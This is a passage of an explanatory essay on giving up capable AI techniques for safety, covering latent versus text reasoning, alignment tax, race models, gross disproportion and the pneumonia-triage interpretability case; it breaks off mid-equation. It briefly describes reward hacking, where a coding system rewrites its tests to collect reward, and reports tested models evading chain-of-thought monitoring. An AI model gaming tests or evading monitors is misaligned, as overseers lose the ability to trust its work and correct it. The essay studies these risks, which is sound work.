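# Giving up capable techniques for safety in AGI design: the trade-off between capability and controllability

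## What it means to give up a technique for safety

Design restraint in artificial intelligence means leaving a capable technique out of a system because of the danger it would bring. Some methods that make an AI system better at its tasks also make it harder for people to understand, predict or correct. Researchers have argued about design restraint both for ordinary software that learns from data and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work.

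Language model reasoning is a current example. The leading models work through hard problems by writing intermediate steps in text, which a person or a monitoring program can read. A laboratory might get better answers if the model instead passed its intermediate results along as long lists of numbers, because turning them into words loses detail. But researchers do not yet know how to read such lists well, so the laboratory has to choose between some extra performance and being able to see how the model reached its answer.

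### How a language model reasons, and how training shapes it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the outputs. No programmer writes the resulting rules, so even the people who trained a network often cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most use a design called the transformer. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes how the model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes the result. After the last layer, the model produces the next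 token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

The number of layers limits how much computing a model can do before it has to produce a token. Frontier models probably have around 100 layers, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Specter Of Neuralese*. From 2024 onward, developers got around this limit with a chain of thought, which is text that a reasoning model writes to itself before it acts or answers. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in and continues from there. Developers did this for performance, and the readable record was a lucky side effect. The record is an imperfect one to rely on because thousands of running models produce far more text than people can read, so other AI systems have to read it, and they make mistakes. The alternative is latent reasoning, informally called "neuralese", which keeps extended reasoning in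 vectors.

Developers improve these chains of thought with reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure returns a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Raschka's example, a model learning to operate a computer receives a task and screenshots, outputs mouse and keyboard actions, and eventually succeeds or fails. Training then uses that result to update the model's weights. Outcome-based training rewards only the final result, not the steps that led to it.

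Reinforcement learning is prone to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the training signal in a way the designers did not want. Suppose a coding system is rewarded whenever a program passes a set of tests. If the system rewrites the tests, it gets the full reward without fixing the program, and training then makes it more likely to rewrite tests again.

### Restraint, guarding and not building

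Capability is how well a system performs tasks, which researchers measure by accuracy, benchmark scores or work done. Controllability is how well people can understand, predict, correct and stop the system. Design restraint means accepting potentially less capability to keep more controllability.

A developer worried about a technique has alternatives to giving it up. A laboratory that keeps its model's reasoning in text, rather than using latent reasoning, is practising restraint. It could instead adopt latent reasoning and guard the model with output filters, activity monitors and tight permissions. It could also postpone building the model or not build it at all. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, chose a mild form of postponement in November 2026, when it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to Business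 Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The delay did not remove any technique from the model.

Another form of not building is to cap capability itself, whatever techniques go into a model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants developers to agree on thresholds that none of them will cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

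Restraint can lower performance on every task the system does, a loss that researchers count as part of the "alignment tax". Guarding keeps the performance, but the guards need maintenance and can fail. Not building the system gives up everything it would have done.

### Inherently safer design

Chemical engineers have compared removing hazards with guarding against them for about fifty years. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He argued that plant designers should try to eliminate a hazard before turning to safety equipment and procedures, an approach that became known as inherently safer design.

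The accident behind much of this thinking was the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, at a plant that oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. As Kletz explained in *Inherently Safer Plants*, only a small part of the raw material reacted on each pass and the rest was recirculated, so the plant held a large stock of hot liquid under pressure. The liquid was above its normal boiling point and would turn to vapour and spray at any leak. Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, put the principal blame on a badly engineered bypass, but add that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable material. Better engineering of the bypass would have prevented that leak, but a smaller stock would have limited the damage from any leak, including ones no engineer had foreseen.

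The Bhopal disaster ten years later illustrated the same point. The Bhopal plant stored methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate that it could have used as fast as it was made. In an article quoted on Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, Kletz wrote that without the storage, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, compared with a hundred tons from a tank.

Dennis Hendershot, a process-safety engineer writing in CEP (2012), a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, sorts safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural ones. Kletz's discussion of fire protection shows why the order matters. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive and does not have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget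 to put it back. If the plant uses a material that does not burn, none of these failures can lead to a fire. Removing a hazard is more dependable than guarding against it because it does not rely on a device or a person to act correctly when needed.

Many of Kletz's examples also save money, since smaller stocks need smaller equipment. One example does involve a sacrifice, and it is closer to the AI problem. Engineers purify helium by passing it over a bed of carbon that liquid nitrogen cools to −196°C. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Engineers can remove this risk by using silica gel, which cannot burn but purifies the helium less efficiently.

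Kletz described his principles as "aims, not panaceas", and two of their limits carry over to AI. A change that reduces one hazard can increase another, as Hendershot points out, so a process is "inherently safer" only with respect to particular hazards. Hendershot also notes that the dangerous property is sometimes the useful one. Gasoline, for example, is worth making because it burns. An AI system's ability to plan may well be like this. If people want the system for its planning, a developer cannot remove the planning and still have the product.

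### Applying the principle to software that learns

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, applied the idea to machine learning. They use the example of an airship, whose designer can either leave out the hydrogen or keep it and add equipment to stop it igniting. For a learning system, they propose requiring models that people can interpret and excluding inputs that have no causal relation to the outcome.

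The cost of this shows up in the mathematics of training. A standard method picks a model $h$ from a set of permitted models $\mathcal{H}$ so as to minimise the average error on $m$ training examples:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the right answer and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Restraint removes models from $\mathcal{H}$ and adds none, so the best possible score on the training data can only stay the same or get worse.

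Any gain from giving up a technique has to appear under conditions the training data did not cover. Varshney and Alemzadeh separate risk, where the probabilities of harm are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where they are not. A complex model may have learned an accidental pattern in its data, and it is very hard to predict how the model will behave once that pattern no longer holds. With an interpretable model, people can find the pattern and remove it. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not accept after-the-fact explanations of an opaque model as a substitute, because such an explanation is not the rule the model uses to decide.

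*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), puts eliminating hazards first but warns that the complexity of frontier AI may rule this out. Its example is training on human preferences, which aims to align a model with what people want but still leaves some risk of harmful output. In such cases developers reduce the risk instead, for instance with guardrails. Removing a hazard is also less certain in AI than in chemistry. An engineer can check that a tank contains no methyl isocyanate, but a developer who leaves out one technique may find that training produces the unwanted behaviour by another route.

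Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI research pays too little attention to designing hazards out. They focus on deployed systems and the organisations around them, and they reject the framing of AI as an existential threat. They also stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. Removing a hazardous technique therefore removes one source of danger, but the developer still has to examine the rest of the system.

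### What a designer can give up

In an AI system the thing to leave out is usually a method or a connection, and the main candidates are these:

- A model type: the designer uses a model that people can read, even though an opaque one would be more accurate.
- A training signal: the designer withholds a reward or a source of feedback that would raise the system's scores but might also teach it unwanted behaviour.
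- Optimisation strength: the designer has the system settle for a good action and stops it from searching for the highest-scoring one.
- A channel to the world: the designer cuts a connection, such as live internet access, through which the system could do damage.
- Agency: the designer builds a system that answers questions or makes predictions and does not pursue goals by acting.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties, although people often think of agency as part of intelligence. It expects the greatest unpredictability and risk when a system has a lot of all three. On that view, a developer could lower the danger by limiting a system's autonomy while keeping it very competent.

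### Why capability and controllability conflict, and when they rise together

Capability and controllability conflict partly because overseers cannot fully predict what a system will do in a domain where it is more capable than they are. Anyone who could predict its every move could perform just as well. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, call this unpredictability Vingean uncertainty. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can be fairly confident of losing but still unable to predict the moves. More capable systems also have more ways to reach a goal, and the overseers have more possible side effects to check.

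Capability and controllability do not always conflict. A system that follows instructions better is both more useful and easier to direct. Chain of thought raised performance and also gave overseers something to read. Burden and Hernández-Orallo note that a very incompetent system is a hazard too, because it fails at the duties people gave it.

Controllability also has several parts, and one can improve while another gets worse. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their chains of thought when instructed to in tests.

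Burden and Hernández-Orallo try to make such comparisons more precise by treating capability, generality and control as matters of degree. In their toy setting, an agent has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal square on a grid, and some grids contain pits that the agent cannot leave. They define a grid's difficulty as the probability that an agent moving at random would fail on it. They then plot an agent's success rate against difficulty and take the area under the curve as its capability. The steepness of the curve indicates generality. If two agents have the same capability, the more general one solves nearly every grid up to some level of difficulty, after which its success rate falls sharply.

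Control, in their sense, belongs to the agent and is a different thing from controllability. They measure it as

$$c(\pi,\mu) = H_{max} - H(\mu,\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or spread, of the squares that agent $\pi$ is expected to visit on grid $\mu$, and $H_{max}$ is the largest value that entropy can take. An agent that heads straight for the goal has high control and a random wanderer has very little. High control in this sense helps people predict an agent. It does not help them correct or stop one, since an agent can head very steadily towards a goal that nobody is able to change.

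They also argue that more control means less risk, which they define as the probability of falling into a pit, because an agent that rarely strays from a successful path will rarely meet one. This argument is narrower than it seems, because their overall score averages control only across grids where the agent already succeeds almost every time. Falling into a pit rules out success, so the risk on those grids is already small. On the other grids, an agent could behave consistently and still walk into a pit every time.

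Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect control to rise with capability in many cases, but their grid also allows for agents that are high in one and low in the other, and they ask other researchers to measure how strong the link is. To find out whether dropping a technique would make a system more controllable, a developer has to measure both capability and control, with and without the technique.

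## How designers weigh what is lost

### The alignment tax

A developer who leaves out a capable technique accepts what AI researchers call an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with the best unsafe alternative. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, also calls it a "safety tax".

The idea goes back at least to 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, published "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". The EA Forum entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a talk on the subject in 2020, with distinguishing two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can pay it, either because someone persuades them to or because they coordinate so that all of them pay. Researchers can also reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing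 algorithms easier to align. For example, a laboratory that gives up latent reasoning is paying the tax, while a researcher who makes reasoning in text work just as well is reducing it.

On the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect real cases to fall in between.

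CeSIA's *AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, lists research effort, compute (processing power), engineering time and delays in deployment as forms of the tax. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model it as a budget that developers split between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete.

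It matters which form the tax takes:

- A tax on performance makes the finished system worse at its tasks, and the developer may have no way to buy the lost performance back.
- A tax on compute leaves the answers as good but makes them more expensive, for example because a second model has to check every output.
- A tax on time means that the same system arrives later. The developer pays it only once, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

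One form of loss can turn into another. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models laboratories that use half their compute for capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they halve the research share, they take 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because their stock of compute keeps growing.

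### Comparing the loss with the harm avoided

The basic test for giving up a technique compares the expected harm avoided with the value lost. Let $V$ be the value the technique would add, $\Delta p$ the increase in the probability of a disaster, and $L$ the size of the loss if the disaster happens. The developer should forgo the technique if

$$\Delta p \times L > V$$

In a hypothetical case, a technique adds 20 units of value but raises the probability of a 50,000-unit loss by 0.1 percentage points. Giving it up loses the 20 units but avoids an expected 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 units of harm, so restraint has the higher expected value. The two options break even at an added risk of 0.04 percentage points.

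The developer should also compare restraint with guarding, which means using the technique with filters and monitors in place. Suppose that, in the same invented case, these guards cause a loss of 2 units and remove half of the added risk. With 25 units of expected harm remaining, the total loss is 27 units, which is worse than the 20 units lost through restraint. If the guards remove 80% of the risk, the total falls to 12 and guarding is better. The case for restraint therefore depends on how well the guards work, which is hard to know when the technique also makes the system harder to monitor.

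The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a reason companies may invest too little in preventing them. If the laboratory in the example bore only a tenth of the loss, it would weigh 5 units of expected harm against 20 units of value and use the technique. The value can also be large, since economic incentives to build AI agents make autonomy hard to give up.

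Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that comparing safety with usefulness is a good model of a developer that seeks the most safety for a given loss of usefulness, but a poor one when the pressure for safety comes from regulators or members of the public with different beliefs about the danger. These groups may find it easier to demand a measure that reduces little risk than one that reduces a lot.

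### When a rival will use the technique anyway

The most common objection to restraint is that it achieves nothing if someone else uses the technique. In the invented example, suppose a rival has an 80% chance of using it whatever the first laboratory does, and the risk is the same whether one laboratory uses it or both do. The first laboratory's restraint then prevents the added risk only in the 20% of cases where the rival also holds back. It avoids 0.2 × 50 = 10 units of expected harm but gives up 20 units of benefit, so it is not worthwhile.

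An agreement between the two laboratories still passes. Even if each gives up 20 units of value, together they lose 40 and avoid the full 50. This is the basic reason for laboratories to make joint commitments.

However, the objection also depends on the example's assumption that a second user adds no risk. This might be right if the danger comes from the technique becoming known at all. But if each laboratory's system could independently get out of control, each adds its own risk. When the probabilities are this small, the risks roughly add up, so a developer who holds back alone avoids nearly the full 50 units even if the rival is certain to go ahead. A developer who says "they will do it anyway" therefore has to show that the two risks overlap.

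Gan's model is an intermediate case. If three laboratories race through the 18-month period, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one of them cuts capability research almost to zero, the other two lower their research share from 50% to 35% of compute, and the probability falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three slow down equally, it falls to 6%. One laboratory's cut therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would. Gan presents these figures as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of the real danger.

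Gan also uses the model to explain why a racing laboratory is so reluctant to wait. He calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the period) before a laboratory would accept it. For the industry as a whole, a reduction of 0.25% a month would make up for getting the profits later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which raises the requirement from 0.25% to 0.75%. The other 7.5 percentage points come from the improved chance of winning the market from not waiting.

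### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. In it, $n$ teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

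A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. On the other side, the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the probability of disaster, at an expected cost of $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

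$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as this is below 1. If it is 1 or more, every team chooses total safety. More teams and more enmity both lower $s$.

Knowledge changes what the teams do. When each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for their weakness. When all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its precautions only as far as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, so a close race is a dangerous one. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the formulas in the model give these probabilities of disaster:

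| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams never make the race safer when capabilities are unknown or public. They can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be one of the weak, risk-taking ones.

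The most useful number in the model for a designer is $\mu$. When $\mu$ is high, differences in capability decide the race, and a team gains very little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains little, which amounts to Christiano's proposal to reduce the tax.

The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that gaining one unit of safety always means losing one unit of score, although some techniques, such as chain of thought, have improved both performance and oversight. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all firms equally. Finally, it assumes that each team sets its safety level only once, so no team can respond when another speeds up.

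That last assumption matters for the finding about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (where neither firm gains by changing its plan alone), and the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

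This weakens the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway. In the intermediate range, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, so the 0.8 in the invented example would partly depend on what the laboratories expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency therefore helps in their model, although it adds danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find both effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close.

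Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when a rivalry is only moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state holds off on a risky technology until it has caught up. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. The experiment was a simplified game, so it is weak evidence of how often a real company would make that choice, but it suggests that a laboratory that holds back while ahead faces different pressures from one that holds back while behind.

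In some models of an AI race, stopping can be the better choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers governments choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The advantage of winning is a variable, and a government that expects to gain little from coming first may prefer to pause out of self-interest alone, because the risk can outweigh the gain.

### When safety research fails to lower risk

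Competition can undo the benefit of reducing the alignment tax. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this problem built by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. The model centers on a curve that gives the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance is safer.

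Instead of keeping performance the same, the company can use the breakthrough to build a more capable and riskier system and gain on its competitors. Economists call this risk compensation. The usual examples are seat belts and bicycle helmets, whose users offset part of the added safety by being less careful. In a race between AI companies, the extra risk-taking can offset all of the safety gained from the breakthrough.

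Whether a safety breakthrough reduces risk depends on how much companies were already holding back performance. A company that ignores safety may already be at what the model calls the performance boundary, where further gains are too expensive. If so, it won't use the breakthrough to increase performance, and the risk falls. A company that cares somewhat about safety has been holding performance back, and a small breakthrough may lead it to hold back less. In that case, only a large breakthrough is sure to reduce the risk, because it takes the company to the boundary.

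A developer who practises design restraint is in this position. Suppose a laboratory has given up latent reasoning, and researchers then invent a partly reliable way to read it. The laboratory may adopt latent reasoning, and its system could end up about as risky as before. In that case, society would still benefit from a more capable system, but the new tool would not have made it safer.

One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and doubted that developers were holding back much. If they are already going nearly as fast as they can, safety research does not have the drawback of encouraging them to take more risks. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks suggests some restraint, but not very much.

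In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their original speed. Instead, they raise the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to sustain restraint, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

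### Gross disproportion

The expected-harm test treats a unit of value and a unit of expected harm as equal, but British safety law does not. It requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, a standard that engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner had died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway fell on him, and the court had to decide whether the Coal Board should have shored it up. Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can decline the precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

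Applied to AI design, the precaution is leaving the technique out and the sacrifice is the value it would have added. The developer could then use the technique only if

$$V > k \times \Delta p \times L$$

where $k$ is a number well above 1. The judgment gives no figure for it. With $k = 3$, chosen only for illustration, the break-even risk in the invented example drops from 0.04 to about 0.013 percentage points. The result for lone restraint changes as well. It costs 20 units and avoids 10, so it fails the plain test, but 20 is less than 3 × 10 and the developer would have to leave the technique out despite the rival.

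The rule also determines who loses when the evidence is poor. Under the plain test, the developer uses the technique unless people who want restraint can show that it is dangerous. Under *Edwards*, the developer has to show that the danger is small enough. The *Edwards* approach seems sensible for AI, because the developer has the model, the training records and the test results, and outsiders mostly do not.

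Judging gross disproportion still requires comparing quantities. Mine owners had long experience of roof falls, so they could estimate how often an unsupported roadway would collapse. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Published estimates of the danger differ widely. Gan takes a 75% estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which uses it for full-speed development up to AI that outperforms top human experts. The forecasters at Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. These estimates cover different events over different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

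A designer also needs to estimate how much one technique adds to the total risk, which is even harder. In the invented example, adding 0.01 percentage points of risk means 5 units of expected harm, and adding 1 percentage point means 500. Giving up the technique loses 20 units in both cases. Two careful people could therefore reach opposite decisions because they estimate the added risk differently, and no experiment could directly measure such small probabilities of catastrophe.

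Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem. With equal weight on 0.01 and 1 percentage points, the average is 0.505 percentage points, or about 250 units of expected harm, nearly all of it from the higher estimate. When the possible loss is very large, the most pessimistic estimate that anyone takes seriously tends to determine the decision.

A designer can start from the break-even point and look for evidence on whether the technique could plausibly add 0.04 percentage points of risk. Tests can compare how often a system games its reward or evades its monitors with and without the technique. The results can make a risk above the break-even point more or less believable, though they don't measure the probability of a catastrophe.

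Some conclusions also hold across a wide range of probabilities. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, a common rule still cuts it to 3.8%. But competition for the market then accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule, on average 44% rather than 65%. In Gan's model, slowing down helps only if safety research makes progress during the delay. Otherwise, it just lengthens the exposure to danger.

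The precautionary principle is a different response to unknown probabilities. In the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes a risky activity to prove that it is safe.

The best argument for precaution in AI design is that leaving out a harmless technique is easier to correct than including a catastrophic one. A developer can add the harmless technique later, once researchers understand it, and loses only the value it would have provided in the meantime, but may have no chance to remove the catastrophic one. This argument is strongest when the wait is short and people use it to study the technique, and weaker when a rival gains a permanent lead during the wait.

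Critics reply that precaution also harms people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, including precaution itself, because every option carries risks. A drug regulator that demands another year of trials protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die that year for lack of the drug. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say which patients the drug would have saved.

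This objection also applies to the gross-disproportion test. Lord Justice Asquith counted money, time and trouble as the sacrifice, and it is reasonable to make a mine owner spend several pounds to avoid one pound's worth of expected injury. But if the 20 units in the invented example are lives that a better medical system would have saved, the developer needs a separate reason to count each life on the other side three times. The developer would have to argue, for instance, that a catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths because society could not recover from it.

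Restraint can even raise the risk of catastrophe if the system it weakens would have helped defend people against dangerous AI built by someone else. Suppose that leaving the technique out adds 0.07 percentage points to the chance that another developer's system causes the same 50,000-unit loss. That adds 35 units of expected loss, which brings the total expected loss from restraint to 55, so the technique now passes the test it originally failed.

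## A readable model instead of the most accurate one: pneumonia triage

In the 1990s, researchers on a project based at the University of Pittsburgh trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger. It was their most accurate model, but they could not see what it had learned, so they decided not to try it on patients and went ahead with a simpler model that people could read.

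A doctor can admit a pneumonia patient to hospital or prescribe antibiotics to take at home. In the United States at that time, inpatient care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, and a hospital stay can be dangerous for someone with a weak immune system. The project's goal was therefore a model that would identify patients who could safely stay at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wrote that the ideal model would need only a few findings and be simple enough for a physician to work out on paper.

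The researchers tried many methods. Logistic regression multiplies each finding, such as age or blood pressure, by a weight and adds up the results. A rule learner produces rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". People can read and edit both kinds of model. A neural network passes the findings through a layer of intermediate units. One version averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) called the neural network a "black box" in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They found it difficult to inspect what a trained network had learned, or to add medical knowledge that was missing from the data.

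### How much accuracy was at stake

Researchers usually compare such models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The model gives every patient a risk score, and the doctor admits patients whose score is above some threshold. A low threshold catches nearly everyone who will do badly but also admits many people who would have been fine. The curve plots the share of endangered patients caught against the share of safe patients admitted, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

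$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(X^{+}) > s(X^{-})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the risk score, $X^{+}$ is a random patient who did badly, and $X^{-}$ is a random patient who did not. Ties count as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

People who retell this case usually give the network an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Those figures come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used records of 2,287 patients. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. These AUCs mean that if one patient who had a dire outcome and one who did not were picked at random, the network would give the first a higher score about 86% of the time, and logistic regression about 77%.

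This gap exaggerates what the researchers gave up for a readable model. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. The rule learner scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 on a larger set of 14,199 patients. In a 1997 study of those patients, Cooper and colleagues counted the deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive. The resulting error rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

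Small differences can matter when a disease is common. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the network would admit 42.6% of their test patients, whereas doctors had admitted 59.2%. Five of the 394 patients it would have sent home had a dire outcome, as did five of the 280 whom doctors sent home. The same reduction in admissions across emergency departments in the United States would have saved $1.479 billion a year in 1994 dollars. That saving is relative to doctors' decisions, and a readable model would also have saved money. Each percentage point of admissions was worth about $89 million, so a readable model that admitted two more patients in every hundred than the network would have cost about $178 million more a year.

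A single score can also be a poor guide to which model is best for patients. Ambrosino and colleagues trained their rule learner with different penalties for labeling a patient low-risk when that patient later died. When the penalty was the same as for the opposite error, the model classified 89.9% of test patients correctly, but nearly 10% of the patients it labeled low-risk had died. When the penalty was 30 times as large, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but only 1% of the patients labeled low-risk had died. The doctors on the project wanted a model like the second.

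### The asthma rule

On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

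The models were trained on what doctors found when a patient arrived and whether the patient survived. The data left out the treatment in between, so a method that maximized predictive accuracy would associate asthma with lower risk. If a hospital then used the prediction to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would lose the care that had kept them alive.

Ordinary testing could not have exposed the error. The researchers tested their models on patients from the same hospitals, who had received the same care, so a model that gave asthmatics a low risk score would have performed better. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumed that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but this was not true of the asthmatics. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have revealed the problem, but it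 would also have sent some very sick people home, and the researchers considered it unethical.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the team was sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. Logistic regression had learned it too, but the researchers could fix that model by changing the weight on asthma from negative to positive. They could also have repaired the network by retraining it without asthmatics, removing asthma from its inputs, or relabeling the asthmatics in the training data as if they had died. They decided against using the network because it might contain similar errors that nobody knew to look for. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk and recommended sending them home.

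This argument holds even if the network was no worse than the readable models. All of them learned from the same flawed data, and the readable ones made the flaw visible. The network's extra accuracy may even have been a concern, because a model that fits the data more closely can learn more of its misleading patterns.

The evidence for the story is fairly thin. The 1997 study reports neither the asthma rule nor the decision against the network, and the 2005 study still treats the network as a candidate for use in hospitals. The account comes from the 2015 paper, although its first author, Rich Caruana, worked on the original project. Nobody seems to have shown directly that the network had learned the asthma pattern, but this is very plausible because two other methods found the pattern in the data.

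### A readable model catches up

By 2015 there were better readable models. Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which gives each finding its own curve and adds up the results. They also allowed some pairs of findings to have a joint effect:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

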